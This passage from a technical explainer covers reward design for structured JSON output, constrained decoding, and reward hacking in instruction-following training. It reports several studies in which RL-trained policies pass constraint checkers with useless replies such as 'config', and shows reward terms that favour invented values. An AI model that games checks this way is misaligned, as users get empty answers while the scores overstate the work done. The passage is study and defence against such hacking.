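The algorithm adds the two advantages and updates the policy with PPO. It also updates the reward model at every step. A reward model that keeps learning from the policy's latest responses has a better chance of correcting errors the policy has begun to exploit, which is the problem that led DeepSeek's developers to avoid trained graders for reasoning. Updating the reward model adds computation to every step.

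The validator scores the proportion of tokens in the response that are correct. When the text doesn't parse, the code splits it at the error, pads it with control characters and validates what remains. An invoice object that lacks only its closing bracket would presumably get most of the credit, whereas a pass/fail parsing check would score it 0. An empty object, `{}`, could also score well because it contains no wrong tokens and the proportion is relative to the response's own length, so developers who copy this idea may want to test that case.

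Lu and colleagues also trained the model to plan as it writes by putting its reasoning in a comment before each part of the object. The validator ignores these comments, but standard JSON doesn't permit them, so an application with an ordinary parser would have to strip them first.

The next table shows the share of SchemaBench responses that passed. The last column shows the score on a separate benchmark of calls to software tools.

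| Model and training | Complex schemas | All three tasks | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, as released | 64.3 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 60.6 | 52.7 |
| with reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 79.7 | 70.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, as released | 49.8 | 28.5 | 35.7 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 71.7 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| with reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 72.5 | 57.0 |

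The paper's claim of "up to 16% improvement" on complex JSON seems to refer to the rise from 74.6 to 90.5, about 16 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without extra training, scored 84.5 on complex schemas and 61.1 overall. The comparison with fine-tuning probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because the researchers lacked good examples to fine-tune on. On tool calls, the smaller model did better with fine-tuning, although the researchers present that model's 57.0 in the text as another success for reinforcement learning.

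The validator's partial credit also contributed less than the planning comments. In shorter runs of 10,000 samples with the 3B model, an all-or-nothing reward raised the overall score from 28.5 to 31.2. Adding partial credit brought it to 35.6, while adding the comments instead of partial credit brought it to 44.9. No run isolates the trained reward model, so the experiment gives little guidance on whether training a small one for JSON is worthwhile.

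The reasoning scores are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues had the models answer maths and knowledge questions inside a schema, and report that reinforcement learning preserved general ability better than fine-tuning. On one set of 500 maths problems, the 8B model fell from 85.6 to 63.8 after fine-tuning but reached 88.0 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored only 41.4 on the same problems, which suggests something other than mathematical ability affected the result. On a broad knowledge test, though, the 3B model lost more from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning.

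### Comparing values, with length as a stand-in

An extraction task needs a reward that covers the values as well. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, built one for ThinkJSON, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that turns manufacturing records into structured data. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{fields with matching values}}{\text{different field names in both objects}} + \frac{\min(\ell, \ell^*)}{\max(\ell, \ell^*)}\right)$$

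where $\ell$ is the length of the policy's object and $\ell^*$ that of the correct one. The code rounds the result to one decimal place, and an answer that doesn't parse gets 0. As in *DeepSeek-R1*, a separate reward of 0 or 1 checks that the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags. The JSON reward uses only the text between the answer tags, so an application has to extract the object in the same way.

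The length term is meant to reward completeness, but it also rewards wrong content of the right length. An invoice object with a wrong total and a wrong date would score 0 on matching values and 1 on length, for a reward of 0.5. The paper's pseudocode doesn't specify whether length means fields or characters. If it counts fields, an invented date and a `null` both get 0.8 when the email does state the date. If it counts characters, the invented date still gets 0.8 but the `null` gets 0.7 because it is shorter than a date, so the reward would be higher for inventing a date than for leaving it blank.

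The matching term is also crude, because it compares only the outermost fields. The manufacturing schemas nest their content in sections and subsections, so one wrong value deep inside a section makes the whole outer field count as a mismatch. For such documents, comparing the innermost values individually, as Singh and colleagues do, would give a more informative score than adding a length term.

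ThinkJSON used synthetic training data. Language models wrote filled-in JSON objects, then turned each one into a text that scattered the same information among filler paragraphs and odd table layouts. Training with GRPO on 20,000 of these examples took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors. Supervised fine-tuning on another 10,000 examples, with written reasoning, took about three hours on a single processor.

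In a test on 6,500 records, ThinkJSON filled in 62.4% of fields correctly on average, compared with 42.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Extraneous or malformed tokens made up 0.3% of ThinkJSON's extracted JSON, compared with about 11% for each of the other two. These results are impressive for such a small model, but they don't show that the reward was responsible, because the comparison includes no version trained with only reinforcement learning or only fine-tuning. ThinkJSON was also trained specifically for this kind of conversion, while the other two models were not. It still got more than a third of the fields wrong, which would be far too many for the regulated records the company had in mind.

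### What each component contributes

A developer can test whether a component of a reward has any effect by training again without it. Hu and Wu (2025) did this in *RL-Struct* for a five-part reward, using GRPO on a four-billion-parameter model that writes recipes as JSON. The reward gives 1 point if all required field names appear, 1 if `json.loads` succeeds, up to 0.5 for overlap with the reference answer, and up to 0.4 for a code fence labelled as JSON. It subtracts 0.01 when the length is outside a set range.

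| Reward | Parses | Correct structure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Without the parsing reward | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Without the field-name reward | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| Without the code-fence reward | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

When the reward gave no points for field names, the policy produced objects that parsed but often lacked a required field, such as the cooking steps. It kept the names but broke the syntax when the reward gave no points for parsing. The content score, which combines word overlap with a judge's rating, hardly changed in any of these runs. The researchers didn't try removing the content reward, so the table doesn't show whether it improved the content.

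The code-fence reward conflicts with a JSON-only rule. Taken literally, the formulas give a bare object 2 points before content is scored and a fenced one 1.4, because the fence makes `json.loads` fail on the whole response. If the actual code strips the fence before parsing, the fenced object gets 2.4, and training would teach the policy to add the fence that the rule forbids. Hu and Wu wanted fences because some programs look for them. A developer whose program expects bare JSON should leave this component out.

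*RL-Struct* is a small preprint and needs cautious reading. Its weights imply a maximum reward of 2.9, but a figure caption gives 3.2. The "zero-shot" scores in its recipe table are from GPT-3.5, not from the paper's own model before training. Removing the field-name reward lowered the structure score by 44 points, which is large enough to take seriously. The differences in the last row are all below four points and are not strong evidence.

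In the full training run, the parsing reward rose quickly during the first 100 steps, and the content reward rose more slowly afterwards. Hu and Wu describe this order of learning as natural and helpful. It also fits the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which the policy learns the easier part first and may stall there. The policy didn't stall in this run, though most of the remaining failures were wrong values in valid JSON or minor slips such as a trailing comma.

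### Scoring only the fields the prompt requested

A grader can also fail because it checks for something that isn't in the prompt. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *From Numbers to Judgment*, found this error in their own benchmark, which tests models on the finances of European property companies. An early version of the prompt requested only the main fields, but the code graded details inside them, so some tasks scored 0% regardless of the model's ability. The corrected schema contains only fields that the prompt requests and the code scores.

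Their score for a response is

$$S = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid}] \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{valid}]$ is 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise, $s_j$ is the score for field $j$, between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The rule for each field depends on its content. Categories must match after the code has converted known synonyms, and numbers may differ from the correct figure by a set percentage. Some fields count only if they are all correct together, such as the type, unit and threshold of a loan condition and whether the company breaches it.

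Suppose the invoice grader also scores a `currency` field that the prompt doesn't mention. With a weighted sum, all responses that follow the prompt lose the same number of points, which doesn't affect how they compare. But a response that adds the unrequested field would score higher, so training would reward departing from the prompt. If all the fields have to be correct together, every response that follows the prompt gets 0 and most groups provide no training signal. Unit-testing the grader on ideal responses written from the prompt alone would reveal the mismatch before training.

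Taghavi and Bhavani used the same score as the GRPO reward for a nine-billion-parameter model, with only 70 training examples. The model's average score rose from 67.4% to 82.6% on 35 examples from companies outside the training data. On a separate development set of 25 examples, the gain was 12.0 points when the model sampled answers with some randomness, but only 3.4 when it always chose the most probable token. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making sampled answers more consistent, and an application that already avoids random sampling might gain less. The sets are also small, and the reward and the test use the same code, so any loophole in the scoring would raise both the reward and the test score.

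They therefore also recorded the parts of the reward separately. One yes/no field, for whether a company would breach a loan condition, had a weight of 0.45, so a policy might have learned to predict a breach every time. The bonus for breaches appeared in only 5.5% of the 15,360 training responses, which rules out that shortcut. For the invoice assistant, a developer could log the score for each field, the share of `null` dates and the most common date. If the policy started giving 30 April for every email, the total score might still rise, but the log would show the repeated date.

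## Training the format or forcing it during generation

Training makes invalid JSON rarer, but software can block most of it without any training. Before the policy draws each token, the software can set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. With this technique, called constrained decoding, a developer may not need a format grader.

### Blocking invalid tokens step by step

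Suppose the invoice schema requires one field, `invoice_total`, which must be a number, and permits no others. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure with a schema of this kind. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string. Here the rules require an opening bracket, the field name in quotation marks, a colon, a number and a closing bracket. After each token, the software uses these rules and the text so far to determine which tokens may come next.

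At the start, the policy may favour the word "Here", as in "Here is the JSON:", but only an opening bracket or a space is valid. After `{"inv`, the policy can only complete the field name. After the colon, it can write a digit or a minus sign but not a euro sign.

Suppose the policy now gives 50% to 1840, 10% to 1804 and 40% to invalid tokens, and treat each number as one token for simplicity. The software removes the invalid 40% and divides the other probabilities by 0.6, so 1840 gets 83% and 1804 gets 17%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

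$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

where $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ the text so far, $V_C$ the set of valid tokens and $Z_t$ their total probability, here 0.6. The wrong total is still a fifth as likely as the right one, because the grammar accepts any number.

### What can still go wrong

Constrained decoding can also make a false value more likely. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that it checks only whether the next token is valid, not where that token is likely to lead.

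Constrained decoding can change how often a policy gives each valid answer. Suppose the email says "Payment terms as usual" and the schema permits a date or `null` for `due_date`. The policy starts the value with a quotation mark 90% of the time and writes `null` otherwise. After the quotation mark, it continues with "as usual" 90% of the time and with a date 10% of the time. Without constraints, it returns an invented date in 9% of responses, `null` in 10% and an invalid value in 81%. Sampling until a response passes would therefore give `null` 53% of the time and an invented date 47% of the time. Constrained decoding accepts the quotation mark, since a date could follow, and then blocks "as usual", so it gives an invented date 90% of the time. Researchers have developed methods that approximate the original proportions among valid responses, but Lee and colleagues note that sampling from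 them exactly is intractable.

The schema also needs a valid way to indicate missing information. One of OpenAI's example schemas, for extracting tasks from meeting notes, allows `null` for a due date that isn't in the notes. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* describes a receipt reader that receives a picture of an elephant. The model should be able to reply that the picture isn't a receipt, but a schema with only receipt fields doesn't allow that reply.

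OpenAI says the output may not fit the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches the length limit before it closes the object. Nguyen and colleagues had models put their reasoning and answer to grade-school maths problems in one JSON object. Even with constrained decoding, only 88.4% of the objects from Qwen3.5-2B parsed. The likely cause is the limit on output length, since the experiment capped reasoning at 600 tokens.

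### From one vendor's feature to a common one

In August 2024, OpenAI published a comparison of training alone with training plus constrained decoding. A version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas produced output that fitted the schema 93% of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. OpenAI's constrained decoding supported only part of JSON Schema, and the first request with a new schema typically took up to ten seconds longer, or up to a minute for a complex one, while the software prepared the grammar.

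Such features have since become common. In their 2026 tests, Lee and colleagues used built-in JSON enforcement from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though only OpenAI's interface also accepted grammars for formats such as XML. According to dottxt's *Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*, every provider and open-source serving engine now offers structured outputs, but companies that use them at scale are still frustrated. Dottxt makes the open-source engine Outlines and was announcing a competing service.

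### How much of a schema the engines enforce

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on schemas from real software, drawn from a collection of 9,558. They counted a test as a success if the system accepted the schema and the model's output was valid. The table compares GitHub schemas that have 10 to 30 fields with those that have 100 to 500. The third column covers only the larger schemas that the system accepted.

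| System | Valid, 10–30 fields (%) | Valid, 100–500 fields (%) | Valid if accepted, 100–500 fields (%) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 65 | 13 | 13 | 15.8 |
| Guidance | 86 | 41 | 69 | 7.4 |
| llama.cpp | 75 | 39 | 63 | 27.2 |
| XGrammar | 79 | 28 | 41 | – |
| Outlines | 59 | 3 | 6 | 39.8 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 9 | 100 | – |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the schemas but was reliable on those it accepted. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second limit. Generation with Guidance was faster than generation without constraints, because Guidance can skip the model's computation for tokens the grammar has already determined, such as the rest of a field name. The times were measured on the smaller schemas, with an eight-billion-parameter model.

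The engines can also enforce a schema incorrectly. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar let invalid objects through in 38 categories and Guidance in one. In an example from .txt that would matter for invoices, one engine allows a slash after "2026" in a date field and another does not. JSON Schema requires hyphens in dates, so the engine that allows the slash can produce "2026/05/26", which is invalid. A developer should therefore still run a validator on the finished object, with its date checks turned on.

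Geng and colleagues released their benchmark through the project that develops Guidance, the engine that ranked highest. OpenAI's results aren't directly comparable because its service runs a different model. The tests also date from early 2025, so the ranking may have changed. These systems easily support an invoice schema with two fields.

### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. When a model answered in ordinary text and a second step converted the answer, the results were almost the same as for free text. The strict format helped with some classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis cases, and Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented errors.

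Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the finding on behalf of .txt. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a later re-examination, reports that Kurt blamed the decline for Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly on poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. It calls the rebuttal compelling but still holds that structured outputs can hurt performance. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts on three reasoning tasks and found that accuracy with constrained decoding was the same or higher. On grade-school maths it rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. The results from Kurt and from Geng and colleagues both favour products connected to the people who ran the tests.

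Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON and three other formats. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Most structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all answers. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length had changed most.

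Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. A hidden reasoning phase before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy when answering in JSON, whether or not the interface enforced it. But when OpenAI's interface enforced an XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano's math accuracy fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem.

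Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about enforcement. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in their tests of open models. They also give a proof. Hold the reasoning fixed and suppose that the correct answer $Y^*$ satisfies the constraint. Its probability under constrained decoding is then

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

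Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. The proof doesn't cover reasoning inside the JSON object, because there the constraint can change the reasoning. It also doesn't cover which wrong answers appear. In the due-date example, the correct value, `null`, stays at 10%, while the invented date rises from 9% to 90%. Accuracy wouldn't change, but the accounts department would have far more false dates in its records.

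The two papers also count success differently. To measure reasoning, Lee and colleagues searched for the answer even in outputs that didn't parse. Nguyen and colleagues counted such outputs as wrong, even if the only fault was a code fence around a correct JSON object. Under this rule, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on grade-school maths in unconstrained JSON and 86.7% with constraints. The rule suits an application that can't read fenced output, but the higher score doesn't show that the model reasoned better with constraints.

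Both papers find that asking for the reasoning in JSON can lower accuracy, especially for small models. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to join the last letters of four names. With constrained decoding in both cases, it got 9.8% right when it reasoned inside the JSON object and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 93.3% and 95.7%. Copying a total from an email takes much less reasoning than these tasks, and Lee and colleagues expect that simple extraction may be affected less.

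### A second model that only reformats

Using a large model again to reformat its own answer roughly doubles the number of tokens. A much smaller model can do the reformatting instead, so the large model can answer in ordinary text. *A Small Model Just for Structured Output* describes Osmosis-Structure-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to extract structured data, typically JSON, from such text.

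The Osmosis team reported that this greatly improved the benchmark scores of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 but made little difference to OpenAI's o3. The large models may have been losing points for bad formatting, or they may have found better answers when they could write naturally. The second explanation would fit o3, which already reasons at length before it answers. The team itself guessed that OpenAI secretly ran a second small model behind o3. The description includes no figures to distinguish between these explanations. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that newer commercial models have less to gain.

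A reformatter can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with LLaMA 3 8B. It also has to interpret vague text. If the large model writes "probably the end of the month", the small one must choose between a date and `null`, and a developer would want to include such cases in its training. The developer can also apply constrained decoding to the second step. In Nguyen and colleagues' four-name test, constraining the reformatter raised accuracy by one to three points for each of six models.

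### Where training still pays

Constrained decoding needs access to the model's output stream, as Agarwal and colleagues note, so a company that uses a hosted model depends on what the provider supports. This argument for training is limited, because a developer who can train a model with a custom reward usually runs the model and can constrain it as well. It holds when a provider sells fine-tuning but doesn't support the required format, when customers will run the model in their own software, or when the available engines reject the schema or enforce it badly.

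Allowing the model to reason freely before writing the JSON object used to be a stronger reason to train the format. A grammar applied from the first token prevents this reasoning, whereas a policy trained on the format can learn to reason first and then write the object. Nguyen and colleagues get the same result without training. Their software lets the model write freely until it produces the token that would normally end its response, then applies the grammar to the final object. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments. Training may still help a model that reaches the token limit before settling on an answer.

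The strongest argument for training is that it can teach the policy to choose between valid responses. A grammar can't determine whether `due_date` should be 30 April or `null` for a particular email. Training can also reduce the distortion that constrained decoding causes. If the policy learns to write `null` where it used to write "as usual", the software seldom has to block anything, and the policy is no longer forced to invent a date.

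A developer can leave constrained decoding on during this training. Nearly every response then passes the format check, so the developer can drop the format score and let the reward depend on the values.

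## Passing the check without answering the request

A format checker can apply its rule perfectly and still give full marks to a useless response, as a JSON parser does with the empty object. The prompt in such cases combines a request, which is the task, with one or more constraints on the response. "Extract the total and the due date from this email" is a request, and "return only JSON" is a constraint. The checker tests only the constraint, so training against it can teach the policy to meet the constraint without doing the task.

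### Benchmarks that test only the constraint

The standard tests of instruction following have the same gap. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. A response might have to exceed 400 words or mention "AI" at least three times. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%.

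Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to these 25 types. They built IFBench from 58 new ones, such as including exactly N numbers or writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on its 300 prompts. IFBench reports a strict score for the response as written and a loose score, for which the code also removes the first or last line and some formatting before checking. Under a JSON-only rule, a response that opens with a greeting on its own line would pass the loose check if the rest were valid JSON, even though the greeting would break the parser.

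Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to pass such checks, using a method called IF-RLVR (instruction following with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). They added constraints to ordinary requests, scored each response by the constraints it met, and updated the policy with GRPO. This raised an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge assesses answers to ordinary requests, the same model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

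In one example, the request was to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The trained policy just repeated the keywords in bold and gave no price or profit.

### How much quality a passing score can hide

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the problem on IFBench by comparing constraint satisfaction (the loose score) with response quality (a judge's rating from 1 to 10 of how well the response answers the request). For the leading commercial and open models, they averaged the quality ratings from three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

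Models that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality answers. Weak general ability doesn't explain this, because every model tested both with and without constraints answered the unconstrained requests well. Adding a constraint lowered quality, especially for the models that satisfied constraints most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation in response to one request and scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a success. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, uses only IFBench's constraint score to assess instruction following.

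Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a constraint can force an awkward answer, which the judges may mark down. But an explanation can easily contain five numbers, so the constraint doesn't excuse DeepSeek's reply.

OLMo 3, an openly released family of models, includes versions from before and after its reinforcement learning stage. In all three pairs, the later version scored higher on constraint satisfaction and lower on quality. That stage trained other skills too, so the pairs can't show how much of the decline in quality came from the constraint checks.

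Yoon and colleagues therefore ran IF-RLVR on five configurations: Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning phase, and the Tülu 3 model. The training data contained 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but quality fell in every configuration, with the average dropping from 4.51 to 2.96.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the trained policy passed. It also fell by 1.26 points where both passed, so training replaced good answers that already met the constraint with worse ones. For example, one prompt asked what a Python function does and allowed no word more than five times. The starting model's explanation passed with a quality of 7. After training, the policy replied only "config", which passed with a quality of 1.

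The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If one of eight detailed explanations repeats a word six times, it gets a large negative advantage. A one-word response can't break the rule, so it is the safest choice when the reward measures nothing else. The losses were greatest for constraints on words, where responses also became much shorter.

### The term missing from the reward

Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a response to the full prompt. In logarithms, the rule gives

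$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest sum of the other two. IF-RLVR uses the checker in place of $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability that the response meets the constraints, but has nothing in place of $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response given the request alone. The response "config" meets the limit on repeated words, but it is a very improbable explanation of a function.

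The starting model can estimate the missing term. Its average log-probability per token, given only the request, is

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, $\ell$ averaged −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%. After IF-RLVR it was −5.91, or 0.3%.

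Adding this likelihood to the reward as a fix can teach the policy to repeat itself. When Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus of $\alpha e^{\ell}$ to responses that met at least one constraint, the average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%. Repetition raises the bonus because a language model gives a high probability to a copy of a sentence already in the text. Suppose the first copy has an average log-likelihood of −1.5 per token and nine more copies average −0.1. The whole response then averages −0.24, which an explanation without repetition would be unlikely to reach.

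Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The model then scores both given only the request, which yields $\ell_0$ for the constrained response and $\ell_1$ for the unconstrained one. When $\ell_0 \leq \ell_1$, the reward is

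$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \leq \ell \leq \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints met and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $\ell_0$ happens to exceed $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and only the cut-off at $\ell_1$ applies.

The lower bound matters for a JSON rule. A model asked for an invoice's total, with no format specified, would probably reply in a sentence, so even a perfect JSON object would be improbable given the request alone. CALIF compares the object with the starting model's attempt at the constrained task, which would be improbable for the same reason. The upper bound removes the reward for text more predictable than a natural answer.

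The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Training reward | Satisfaction | Quality | Average $\ell$ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only (IF-RLVR) | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
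| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all pass and two fall within the range, the scores are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the bonus, all four advantages would be zero. This probably explains why values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality. The bonus has less effect when some responses fail, because a useless response that passes a single constraint still scores 1 and a good one that fails scores 0.

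Across the five configurations, CALIF averaged 34.64 for satisfaction and 4.59 for quality. It kept quality at the starting level but achieved less than half of IF-RLVR's gain in satisfaction. Some of the rest of IF-RLVR's gain came from responses like "config", which are useless to users, but the averages don't show how much.

On three other benchmarks, which use judges and detailed criteria, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in only 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in just four comparisons, all on output format and length, which makes those four especially relevant to a developer whose only rule concerns format.

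The quality figures all depend on judges. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the trained policies using a prompt that mentions depth and creativity, so it may have favoured longer answers. When the same judge compared CALIF and IF-RLVR responses side by side, in both orders, CALIF won 1,065 times, lost 222 and tied 213. Human ratings would be a more independent test. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is hardly in doubt given replies as bad as "config".

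A stronger KL anchor was a poor substitute because it also holds back the changes needed to meet the constraint. With $\beta$ raised from 0.001 to 0.05, IF-RLVR kept its starting quality of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

CALIF wouldn't keep wrong dates from reaching the accounts department. "2026-04-30" and "2026-04-15" may be almost equally probable as text, so their likelihood is a poor guide to which is correct.

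### Adding a second grader

Pyatkin and colleagues had already proposed a different repair, a general reward model that scores how good the answer is. With $V$ for the checker's reward and $S$ for the reward model's score, their combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \leq 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

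They chose 7 because it was near the reward model's average score. A response that fails the checks can't earn the bonus, however good it is.

The Tülu 3 model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original 33.5. Its IFEval score was 86.1, about halfway between the scores of the starting model and IF-RLVR, but it scored only 30 on IFBench, losing most of the gain there. CALIF scored 29.8 on IFBench from the same starting model. The scoring may differ slightly between the papers, but there is no sign that CALIF satisfies more constraints than the older method. CALIF's advantage is that it needs no additional model, because it reuses the copy of the starting model that the KL anchor already requires.

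*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge, IntentCheck, that decides whether a response fulfils the purpose of the request. The reward is 1 only if the response passes both IntentCheck and all the constraint checks. In the paper's example, a policy asked for a blog post title inside double angle brackets can meet the constraint by returning `<<title>>`. A useless response like this scores 0, whereas CALIF and the formula above can still give it a positive reward.

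Guo and colleagues selected training prompts that a model passed only some of the time, to reduce the number of groups in which every response fails.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers wrote separate test prompts, called trip wires, and code that recognises typical shortcuts, such as copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries and a letter repeated to reach a required count. The results are never used in the reward, so training can't teach the policy to avoid detection. IntentCheck reduced the share of trip wires that caught a shortcut from 14.5% to 7.6%. With only scripts as graders, the share peaked at 65.7%, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent high rates. One model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite its high rate of shortcuts. The trip wires catch only shortcuts that the researchers had thought of, so the true rates may be higher.

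Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a 30-billion-parameter judge that awarded the same bonus of 0.1. On two models, the judge produced higher quality (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95) but slightly lower satisfaction. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same prompt as the final quality rating. It also had to assess every response during training, while CALIF needs at most one extra pass through the starting model.

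A developer who has the correct totals and dates can check the invoice assistant's output against them directly and needs none of these substitutes. The substitutes are more useful for requests without a single right answer, such as summarizing a supplier's complaint in JSON.

### When the checker itself is wrong

The checkers that passed "config" and "No. 0 1 2 3 4," had no bug. A buggy checker accepts a response that breaks its rule (a false positive) or rejects one that follows it (a false negative). Even a bug-free word counter can't evaluate an explanation. Unit tests for a grader should therefore include useless responses that follow the rule, as well as responses that break it.

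Bugs in checkers are common enough to look for. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that puts up to twenty constraints in one prompt, compared 19 of its checkers with labels from people who had not seen the checkers' verdicts. One checker had counted the opening line of a code fence as a short title. After the researchers fixed this, 18 of the 19 matched the human labels exactly. The other, which required at least two named sources, wrongly rejected 3 of 15 responses. Each checker was tested on only 15 to 31 responses, and fifteen correct verdicts in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%.

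Judges make more errors, especially in unclear cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) tested how well judges could decide whether a response met a single requirement. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on responses that met the requirement and accuracy on those that didn't, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easier cases and 56.0% on the harder ones, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. The benchmark excludes requirements on which four judges agreed at first, so accuracy on ordinary cases should be higher. Its labels agreed with human annotators in only 85% of a sample.

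Grading accuracy depends as much on the kind of constraint as on the choice of judge. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested graders on pairs of responses in which one followed the instructions better. When the worse response broke only rules on length, format or keywords, code picked the better one in 60.6% of pairs and a judge, QwQ-32B, in 31.5%. For rules on style and content, the figures were 13.2% for code and 48.1% for the judge. Scores below 50% are possible presumably because a tie counted as a failure. Peng and colleagues found judges particularly poor on keywords and length, which code can count exactly.

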